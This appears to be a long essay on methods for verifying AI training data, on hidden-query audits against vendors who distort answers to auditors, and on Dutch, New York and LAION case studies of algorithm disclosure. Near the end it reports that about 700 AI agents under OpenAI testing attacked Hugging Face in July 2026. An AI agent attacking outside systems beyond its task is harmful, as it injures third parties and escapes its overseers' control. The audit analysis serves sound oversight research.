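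Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much evidence a single document leaves behind. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs, randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the training data, and repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. For reference, they used the official version of the model, which was trained on the same data without the insertions. No real outsider would have such a good reference model. Even with it, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once when set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents.

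Suppose 1,000 writers try this test on a model whose developer used the work of half of them. The test would correctly flag 19 of the 500 writers whose work the developer used and wrongly flag 5 of the other 500. About one accusation in five would be false, and 481 writers with a genuine complaint would have no evidence. A refined score and a separate threshold for each kind of source raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 31.4%, but the test still missed most documents.

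The test works much better when a text is repeated in the training data or when many texts are tested together. It detected most papers once they had appeared somewhere between four and eight times. For a whole collection, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on it. The number rose to 87 when the only reference was an earlier published version of the model. So a newspaper with a large archive might get an answer where a writer with one essay could not, if it also had similar articles that the developer had certainly not used.

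### Planting evidence in advance

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better methods will not solve the problem. To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the test rarely flags text the model was not trained on. That requires knowing how the model would have behaved without the disputed text, and nobody outside the company can retrain a commercial model to find out. Comparing the text with newer articles repeats the Wikipedia mistake. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts fails because other people quote the published version, so a model can learn its wording without training on the article itself.

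Their alternative is to plant evidence before the developer collects the data. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, someone measures how well the model predicts that number and ranks it against all the numbers the site could have drawn. If the model didn't learn from the article, the real number has no reason to rank highly:

false-positive rate ≤ *k* / *N*

Here *N* is the count of possible numbers, and the accuser treats any rank up to *k* as proof. With a billion possible numbers, the real one has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000 by luck. This limit holds whatever else the developer trained on.

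The formula limits false accusations but not missed detections. A model can learn from an article without retaining its number, and the results of Banaei and colleagues suggest that a number seen once would often leave a trace too faint to detect. Planted numbers cannot help with articles that developers have already collected. Zhang and colleagues also accept long verbatim recitation as proof, although models can sometimes recite a short passage after training only on near-copies of it.

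### Re-running the training

All these methods start with an item that someone already suspects. To show that a list is complete, the developer has to account for the whole training run.

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this, called proof of learning. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals, as checkpoints, and records which data it used between them. A checker picks a checkpoint, repeats the training from there, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the aim was to prove that a developer had used the computing power needed to train a model.

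Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take as much computation as training the model honestly. Other researchers soon produced fakes that took much less. A forger can work backwards from the finished weights, choosing "random" starting weights that are already close to them or inventing training examples that move the weights toward them. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, concluded that nobody can make the method provably secure without a better theory of how training works. A record can also leave out earlier training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains first on privately scraped data and then on the data it declares.

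Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to close these gaps with a method called proof of training data. The developer must derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Changing the data therefore changes both the starting weights and the order, so a forger can no longer work backwards.

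Their second tool relies on the fact that a model is briefly better at text it has just trained on:

memorisation of an item = average loss on unused text − loss on the item

If the training record is accurate, the model's memorisation of each batch of data jumps at the next checkpoint and then fades. Checking 1% of the data for this pattern takes about 1.3% of the computing power used in the original training. In tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, the check detected when a developer had declared data but not trained on it, even when this was only 5% of the declared data in a segment.

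Omissions were harder to catch. Checkers cannot measure how well a model remembers text they have never received, so they have to repeat parts of the training and compare the weights. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. A checker who repeated three at random would certainly find undisclosed data spread over all 18, but would miss data confined to one segment five times out of six. A large addition also moves the weights unusually far, which helps the checker choose which segments to repeat. Choi and colleagues concede that small additions in a few segments would escape, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

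The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance. The provider has to give the checker its data, code and weights, and trust the checker to keep them secret.

### OPEN-1B

Re-running is also weak because two runs of the same training rarely produce exactly the same weights. The checker has to tolerate small differences, so a small addition can go unnoticed. The differences come from rounding. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits will calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Different types of processors add numbers in different orders, so their results diverge over a long training run.

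In September 2026 the company Gensyn released OPEN-1B, a model trained so that anyone can verify each operation on each sample exactly. In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain how they made every machine add in the same order, round in the same way, draw the same random numbers and read the data in the same sequence. The software hashed the model's state after every step. A volunteer can replay a step on a home graphics card or an Apple computer and compare the hashes. An extra document would change the hash, so this method can catch documents left out of a disclosure as well as documents falsely added to it.

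Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps over about a month on 48 Nvidia H100 processors, and Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Exact arithmetic made training about five times slower than standard software on the full cluster, and nearly seven times slower on a single eight-processor machine. Taking the hashes cut the speed by a further 22%. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn used a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute had used for OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

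Replaying the whole run on one home computer would take years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. The guarantee is complete only if together they check every step. If undisclosed data had entered at a single step, checking 8,000 random steps would still miss it nine times out of ten. The volunteers also depend on Gensyn's proprietary software for the arithmetic, and a fault in that software could affect both the original run and the replay.

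Even a complete check would show only that the published data and code produced the model. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that auditing does not remove biases, but they go too far in saying that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. Subliminal learning can pass on a trait that a reader of the data would not notice, and a backdoor planted in the published data would pass every replay. If the city's vendor had built its product on OPEN-1B, the resident would still not know why the claim scored 91.

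### Secure hardware

Gensyn could publish everything because it used public data and had no secret model to protect. A commercial provider would want a check that keeps its data and weights private.

One option is secure hardware, a processor with a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The processor runs an agreed program there and signs a statement of what it ran, using a key the manufacturer built in. An outsider can then check the signature without seeing the data. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, point out that everyone has to trust the manufacturer, and that the need for particular machines limits where regulators can use the method. The signature also covers only what happened inside the sealed area. If the provider brought in a model it had already trained elsewhere, the data used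 to train that model would stay hidden.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics, rather than trust in a manufacturer, to show that a statement about a model is true without revealing the model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without disclosing them. The auditor then chooses test inputs, and the provider runs the model on them and returns the results with a proof that the committed weights produced them.

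The auditor can check the proof without repeating the calculation because the provider has translated the calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than ten points. If the auditor picks one of a billion points at random, a false equation between such polynomials has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of holding there. A few such checks can therefore expose an error anywhere in the calculation.

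Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied this approach in *zkLLMPoT* to language models with up to 13 billion weights. For the largest, a proof about a 512-token input took 131 seconds to produce and less than half a second to check. These times cover only the model's main operations, so a complete proof could take longer. The provider must commit to the weights before it sees the auditor's inputs, so it cannot adjust the model to suit the test. In the city, the auditor could obtain a proven figure for the gap between tenants and homeowners without seeing the vendor's weights.

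Such a proof shows how a fixed model performs but reveals nothing about its training data. It also doesn't show that the vendor uses the same model for real claimants, unless the vendor proves every score. Proving the training itself takes far longer, because the proof has to cover every step. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as OPEN-1B's would take more than two years, even for a model that small.

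The table applies the methods to the vendor's list of 3,000 cases.

| Method | Would it expose padding? | Would it expose omissions? | Who has to trust whom or what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Sometimes, if the vendor padded the list with many cases | Only for cases the auditor already suspects | The auditor trusts that the comparison cases are truly similar |
| Proof of training data | Usually | Only if they are large or widespread | The vendor trusts the auditor with its data, code and weights |
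| Exact replay | Yes, if people replay every step | Yes, on the same condition | The public trusts the replay software and the people who report results |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if all the training took place inside it | Yes, on the same condition | Everyone trusts the manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes, but so far only for small models | Yes, with the same limit | Everyone trusts the cryptography and the software |
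| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | No | No | Everyone trusts the cryptography and the software |

### Hiding the auditor's questions

Most audits have no such proofs and depend on the answers the company sends back. A company that can recognise an auditor's queries can distort the result.

A vendor may not need to distort much to pass an audit. Suppose the auditor tests the product on claims from 200 tenants and 200 homeowners, and the product passes if the two groups' results differ by no more than five percentage points. If the true gap is six points, the vendor can pass by changing two answers, because two answers out of 200 shift a group's result by one point.

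Godinot and colleagues start their defence with check questions, for which the auditor already knows the product's real answer, perhaps from ordinary use. If the vendor alters a share *p* of its answers and cannot recognise the check questions, each one has a chance of 1 − *p* of coming back unaltered. With *k* check questions:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 20 check questions, an auditor has a 10% chance of detecting fraud that alters 0.5% of the answers, as in the example, and a 64% chance if it alters 5%. To catch the smaller fraud 95% of the time, the auditor would need about 600 check questions, which is more than the whole audit contains.

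Godinot and colleagues therefore try to make the vendor alter more answers. The auditor and the vendor first agree on a larger set of claims, say 2,000. The vendor scores all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers at random through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique that hides from a database's owner which entries are read. Each query takes about a tenth of a second on a one-gigabyte database, and the auditor learns no more about the product than in an ordinary audit.

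The vendor now has to falsify answers without knowing which ones will count. Changing ten of the 2,000 would bring the overall gap down to five points, and because that is only 0.5% of the answers, the check questions would be no more likely to expose it. But the vendor would now fail about half the time, because the gap in a random 400 will often be larger than the gap in the full set. To be as safe as possible, it would have to remove the gap altogether by changing 60 answers, or 3%, which twenty check questions would catch about 46% of the time. The benefit therefore comes from the safety margin the vendor needs, and a vendor willing to risk failing can still change very few answers.

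Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect of hiding the audit set for three real datasets, assuming that a company wanted to hide half of its gap. With 50 check questions, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90% for racial differences in COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, and from 20% to 36% for a gender gap in predictions of credit-card default. For hate-speech detection in different languages, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. The smaller language group supplied just 8% of the posts, so the company could close the gap by altering very few answers.

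The check questions work only if the vendor cannot tell them from the others. The vendor may keep a log of every claim it has scored, and could search it for repeats. If it recognised half of the 20 check questions and answered those honestly, the chance of detection would fall from 64% to about 40%. The vendor also knows all 2,000 claims in the agreed set, so it could treat those fairly and keep treating all other claims as it did before.

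For a question about fairness, the city has a simpler option. It already receives the real score for every claimant, so it can give the auditor its own log without involving the vendor. The journalist has no such log and would need either the city's cooperation or a test like the one Godinot and colleagues propose.

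## Has opening deployed systems to outsiders led to their correction?

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a welfare-fraud model much like the invented city's, and journalists eventually obtained nearly all of it. Between 2017 and 2021, the model gave each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score from 0 to 1. Each year, officials investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some investigations only involved checking documents, but in others investigators visited people's homes and reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

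Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that Rotterdam built the model with the consultancy Accenture, using 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on appearance. The model had 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions, such as whether the person was female, and was designed to correct the errors of the trees before it. Nobody could work out who would end up at the top of the list by reading 500 trees, so the journalists had to experiment.

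### What Rotterdam disclosed

The journalists, from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, spent nearly two years getting the material. In response to their first request, Rotterdam released the code that trained the model, a list of the variables and their importance, and the city's own evaluations. In autumn 2022 it agreed to hand over the trained model as well. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of charts instead. The code behind the charts contained the real data, without names or postcodes. The city said this should not have happened and asked the journalists to delete the data. Feathers (2023) adds in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

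With the model and the data, the journalists could test one characteristic at a time. They made two copies of the data, gave everyone in the first poor Dutch language skills and everyone in the second good ones, and scored both. People were 2.2 times as likely to land in the high-risk group with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. They were 1.25 times as likely to land there when listed as women as when listed as men. When the journalists changed every record to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when every record described a single Dutch man.

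This method separates the effect of a characteristic from the effect of whatever usually comes with it. In the unaltered data, parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. When the journalists set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other facts about parents' lives.

The training data revealed a separate problem. It contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of that size would have contained about 880. The model nonetheless relied on age more than on anything else, and gave young people higher scores.

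Rotterdam never disclosed which people in the data had broken the rules, so the journalists could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. They learned from the city's documents that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks had found some irregularity in about 21% of recipients, so a 50% improvement would mean finding irregularities in about 32% of the people checked.

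Finding the language penalty didn't require this much disclosure. Anyone with black-box access and a realistic set of claimants could have found it with the same two-copies method. A table of ages would have shown the shortage of young people. Comparing error rates between groups required the results of past investigations, which the city already had.

### Who stopped the Rotterdam model

Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, more than a year before it gave the journalists a copy, though people often credit the journalists with ending the system. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) states that the city discontinued the system in 2023 after the exposé, but the paper's table of Dutch systems lists it as in use from 2018 to 2021.

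The outside pressure in 2021 came from the city's independent audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam. Its report, *gekleurde technologie*, found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices about the algorithm, that recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in their selection, and that a variable for low literacy might bias the results. The city accepted all six of the office's recommendations. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, it took the algorithm out of use at once. WIRED's article, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, also says the city paused the model after criticism from outside auditors.

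Rotterdam gives a slightly different explanation. It says its own assessments had found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the choice of variables four times. Its code included a script for detecting bias, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it, so it must have made those assessments some other way. Both explanations may well be true. The press plays little part in either, so the case is better evidence for opening systems to official auditors than for disclosing them to the public.

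The journalists' work still had some effect. Rotterdam accepted their overall findings, and after criticism it concluded that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. But it would not share details of the replacement model it was developing.

A much simpler test helped end the use of a vendor's fraud algorithm in Nissewaard, a smaller Dutch municipality. The municipality asked TNO, a Dutch research institute, to examine the product. TNO found that the program gave different results for the same input, according to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. TNO also found it hard to check whether the vendor, Totta Data Lab, met the legal requirements. Anyone who can submit the same case twice can run that test without any disclosure from the vendor.

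### New York's DNA software

Source code mattered far more in a dispute over forensic DNA. In 2011 New York City's crime lab began using its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), to analyse samples containing several people's DNA. The lab used it in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years, and for years refused to show defence lawyers the code. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the lab to give the code to the defence in a gun-possession case. She at first barred the defence from sharing it, but lifted that restriction in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* describes the dispute.

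FST compares two explanations of a sample:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the results if the suspect did not

A ratio above 1 favours the prosecution, and one below 1 favours the defence. The program calculates a ratio for each of 15 places in the DNA, called loci, and multiplies the ratios together. In the gun case, the result was 156 for one weapon and 66 million for the other.

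The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function in the code that left some loci out of the calculation. People carry different genetic variants at each locus. According to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019), the program dropped a locus if the variants found there in the sample together made up 97% or more of those in any one of four reference populations. Such a locus is of little use for assessing most suspects, because nearly everyone has variants that appear in the sample, but it can help clear a suspect who has a rare variant that does not appear.

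Suppose three loci give ratios of 10, 5 and 0.1. Their product is 5, which the lab would call "limited" support for the prosecution. If the program drops the third locus, the product is 50, which the lab would call "moderate" support. The report to the court would not show that the program had left out the evidence favouring the suspect.

The lab had added this function in 2011, after a problem with the program's calculations forced it to take FST offline within months of introducing it. The lab checked the new version's performance but did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission that had approved FST. An official later said the change had not affected the program's methodology.

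Matthews and colleagues tested that claim by running the published code with and without the function on the lab's own 439 validation samples. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 24%. They then compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people whose DNA was not in them, a total of 28,000 comparisons. Turning the function on changed five results to wrongly implicate someone, and changed four the other way.

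Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people, but their evidence is mixed. The program implicated about as many innocent people with the function as without it, though not all the same ones. When the lab's verbal label for a result changed, the change favoured the innocent person more often than not. The criticism of the lab's secrecy is much stronger, because the lab had changed how the program treated a quarter of its own test samples and defendants had no way of knowing.

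Defence lawyers would have struggled to find this without the code. Even a sample mixed in a laboratory has no agreed correct likelihood ratio, so a single result would not look wrong. Someone with a working copy of the program could have noticed that its ratios differed from those calculated using the published method, but the lab withheld the working copy too. Reading the code worked here because people had written FST's rules by hand, unlike those of a machine-learning model such as Rotterdam's.

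The lab phased out FST at the start of 2017, after the defence's review but before the public could read the code. The timing suggests that the review contributed, but the lab never accepted the criticism and went on defending the program. One state judge excluded FST results in two cases in 2014, before any outsider had seen the code, and in two more in October 2017. Defence lawyers asked the state inspector general's office to review every case FST might have affected. When Caproni released the code, the office had not announced whether it would investigate.

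The fight over a rival product, TrueAllele, suggests that such access was still unusual several years later. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) reports that defence experts in one case were first offered a review with pen and paper for notes, and later won an electronic copy they could run and test.

### Child-abuse images in LAION-5B

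LAION, a German non-profit, compiled LAION-5B, a public list of 5.8 billion web images with their captions. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. According to 404 Media, the study found 3,226 suspected cases, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

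Other people had noticed signs of such material before, but nobody had measured the problem. The law was one obstacle, because researchers may not go looking for these images or keep them. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, interviewed Thiel about how the Stanford team managed it without viewing or storing the images:

- They chose links that LAION's own software had rated as likely to be explicit, and sent the addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images by their digital fingerprints.
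- They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally look at the images and confirm what they were.
- They used LAION's numerical descriptions of the confirmed images to find similar ones, and sent those to PhotoDNA as well.

About 30% of the links checked no longer worked, so the models had probably trained on more of this material than anyone could still find.

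Thiel said that the analysis was possible only because the dataset was open. Tests of a finished model would have been much weaker evidence, because a model trained on both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two to produce abuse images without having trained on any. Thiel suspected that other companies' models had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside those companies could check their data.

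LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. According to LAION (2024), it then compared the dataset with more than 16 million fingerprints supplied by child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links. It re-released the dataset in August 2024. LAION complains that it learned about the findings from a journalist one day before the report appeared, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, since earlier notice would have let LAION take the links down sooner. But the person who first brought the problem to Stanford had already tried and failed to get anyone to act.

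Thiel pointed out that anyone who compared the original data with a cleaned version could use the differences to find the illegal images. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, which hid the few thousand links to those images. Anyone with an old copy can use the new version to clean it.

The models were harder to correct, because removing links from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from the images. Thiel thought the models did most of the harm, and estimated that people had built thousands of further models on Stable Diffusion 1.5. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, a company involved in developing Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024. That made the model harder to find but did not affect copies people had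 already downloaded.

Openness therefore led to the dataset's repair, but only after the damage had spread. Thiel said LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image before publication if it had consulted a child-protection organisation.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to find the faults in Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation, before it did any harm. The model used only 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnicity, and was of a type designed to be easy to explain. When journalists asked for its code and documents in January 2023, the city provided them immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what they found.

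The city first tried the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Investigators then checked its results by hand. The table compares Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
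| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appeared unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the fourth it was unfair to Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be mistaken. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, changing the weight of past cases according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality. Most of the gap disappeared in tests.

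From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on real applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the aim was to have fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project in November 2023.

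The city found these problems through its own monitoring. The journalists confirmed them and also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not checked for, and that the retraining had made this worse. Some outsiders had objected much earlier. An article from MIT Technology Review, republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes a letter in which the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart warned that reducing bias against migrants overall might still leave migrant women worse off. A council that represents welfare recipients had also opposed the pilot because the system might discriminate, but the city went ahead despite the objections.

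Outside scrutiny may have influenced the final decision. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias, and that other parties would rightly have objected. The project's staff had wanted another year to improve the model, and they might have got it if the city had published nothing.

Amsterdam also let outsiders test a system without giving them personal data. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But the journalists obtained the model's error rates for different groups, which Rotterdam had refused to provide.

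Ending the pilot did not make Amsterdam's welfare checks fair. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals. The model had been biased against the same groups in the pilot. The city had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city promised a report on human bias in the process, then postponed it several times.

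### Registers, hiring audits and X's ranking code

Smart Check is still listed in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. Its entry, titled *Researchworthiness*, describes the system as out of use and gives an end date of September 2023 but no start date. A resident can learn from the entry that the system existed and what it was for, but cannot test the system.

Registers can also leave out the systems that most need attention. Gemeente.nu reported, apparently in autumn 2024, that about 90 municipalities had published algorithms in the national register and most had not. Rotterdam's own register listed 20 algorithms, but a second investigation by the city's audit office found more than 60 that might carry risks. An outsider relying on the register would not have known to ask about the unlisted ones, while the auditors could look inside the organisation.

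The entry for Rotterdam's fraud model in the city's public register did not lead to the model's suspension. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Leijten (SP)* (2022), the Dutch interior minister explained that the city had set up the register in response to the first audit, so the public description came after the auditors had criticised the model.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use AI to screen workers to have it audited for bias and to post a summary of the audit online, according to Lighthouse Reports. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted one. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that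 the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

Enforcement did little to resolve this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city agency responsible for enforcement. The agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The agency relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants seldom know that software has rejected them, and the agency received hardly any.

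In March 2023, Twitter, now called X, published much of the code that ranks its users' posts. It left out the training data and the trained weights, so outsiders could not run the system to see which posts it would promote. Readers quickly found labels in the code that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. The company said it used the labels only for statistics, and it removed them. Outsiders could confirm that the labels were gone from the published code, but they could not tell whether the ranking had changed.

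### What separated the cases that led to correction

In the cases that led to changes, the examiners had unusual skill and could compare the system's behaviour with a known standard. Matthews and colleagues had samples of known composition, and Thiel had digital fingerprints of known abuse images. They needed very different levels of access.

| System | Access that exposed the fault | Who could act | What happened |
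|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's fraud model | The audit office's inquiry and the city's own tests | The city government | Suspended |
| Nissewaard's fraud algorithm | TNO's examination, including repeated inputs | The municipality | Dropped |
| New York's DNA software | Source code, then a working copy and test samples | The lab, and judges in individual cases | Phased out |
| LAION-5B | The full dataset, with help from child-protection organisations | LAION for the data, and thousands of developers for the models | Data cleaned, models mostly left in circulation |
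| Smart Check | Hand-checked results from a live pilot | The city government | Abandoned |

Only the dataset was repaired and put back into use. The other four systems went out of service. Withdrawing a system protects people from future wrong scores or DNA reports, but does nothing for those it has already harmed. It also does not show whether disclosure helps anyone build a better replacement. Rotterdam would not show its new model to the journalists who had studied the old one.

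In most of these cases, the owner could have carried on but chose not to, perhaps because the evidence was embarrassing or the legal risk too great. Caproni could force the lab to hand over its code, but the lab itself decided to retire the program. Rotterdam's audit office made recommendations. Relying on the owner's choice worked with a city government that had to answer to voters and a non-profit that depended on its reputation among researchers. A vendor has less reason to give in if its customers never hear about the problem.

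Outsiders did not always need detailed disclosure to find faults. Nissewaard's algorithm failed a test that did not require access to its code, and researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis score using a hospital's own records. Disclosing code or data made the most difference when the fault could not be detected from the outputs, as with the dropped DNA evidence and the illegal images.

### Why these cases may mislead

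These are the cases that became public. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries and contacted dozens of cities. It focused on Rotterdam because of the access it obtained there, not because the city's system was especially novel. Outsiders can't tell whether the systems that other cities refused to open are better or worse than Rotterdam's. A refusal usually leaves no findings to report, and when examiners find nothing wrong, the result seldom makes the news.

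The organisations that open their systems are also unlikely to be typical. Rotterdam had suspended its model before handing it over, so it had less to lose. Amsterdam had worked hard to make its model fair and was probably proud of it. France's social security agency, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its model for bias.

Even in the successful cases, it is hard to know what would have happened without disclosure. New York's lab might have replaced FST anyway, since it had a newer tool, and Amsterdam's own staff found the bias in Smart Check. A controlled study could provide better evidence than another exposé. A government with 100 similar systems could open 50 of them, chosen at random, to outside examiners, keep the usual internal checks on all 100, and count the faults corrected in each half after two years. No government appears to have run such a study.

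## Can a few vetted auditors replace public disclosure?

Rotterdam suspended its fraud model after the city's own audit office criticized it, more than a year before any journalist had a copy. This suggests a compromise between secrecy and publication, in which a company opens its system to a few qualified examiners who keep what they see confidential and publish only their conclusions. The examiners could review the vendor's old cases without letting fraudsters study them or competitors copy them.

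Brundage and colleagues propose a detailed plan of this kind for "frontier" developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. Their main precedent is financial auditing, in which accountants read a company's private records and investors rely on the auditors' published opinion.

### The plan for auditing frontier developers

The auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of the models, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from how people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence.

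Vetted auditors would examine the whole company, not just one model. An auditor who looked only at a public chatbot might correctly find that it is well controlled while staff use a more dangerous model with fewer restrictions. Or the company might give the chatbot a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for findings that are true of what the auditor examined but misleading about the company.

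Audits would come in four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors have to take on trust.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Typical access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
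| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, decision records, samples of logs and training data, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, the training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

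Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second, in the near term, for the most advanced companies. Audits at either level are better at catching mistakes than fraud. In January 2026, when they wrote, the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible, partly because the methods for keeping cryptographic records of training are still immature.

The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary or a redacted version that states the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning. The company could correct factual errors first but not influence the conclusions. Each conclusion would come with the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when they changed.

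The plan would be of limited help to the city because the auditors would examine the model provider, not the vendor or the city. A favorable report would not show whether the fraud score flags too many honest tenants. The four kinds of risk also don't cover whether the provider had any right to its training data. The vendor would need its own audit, and even the cheapest level could cost more than a small city pays for the product.

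### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues note that California's law on frontier models did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. OpenAI still invited researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to conduct what was the only outside investigation.

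For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They could describe the general terms of their access, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which is as much as some estimates of the cost of an entire audit at the first level.

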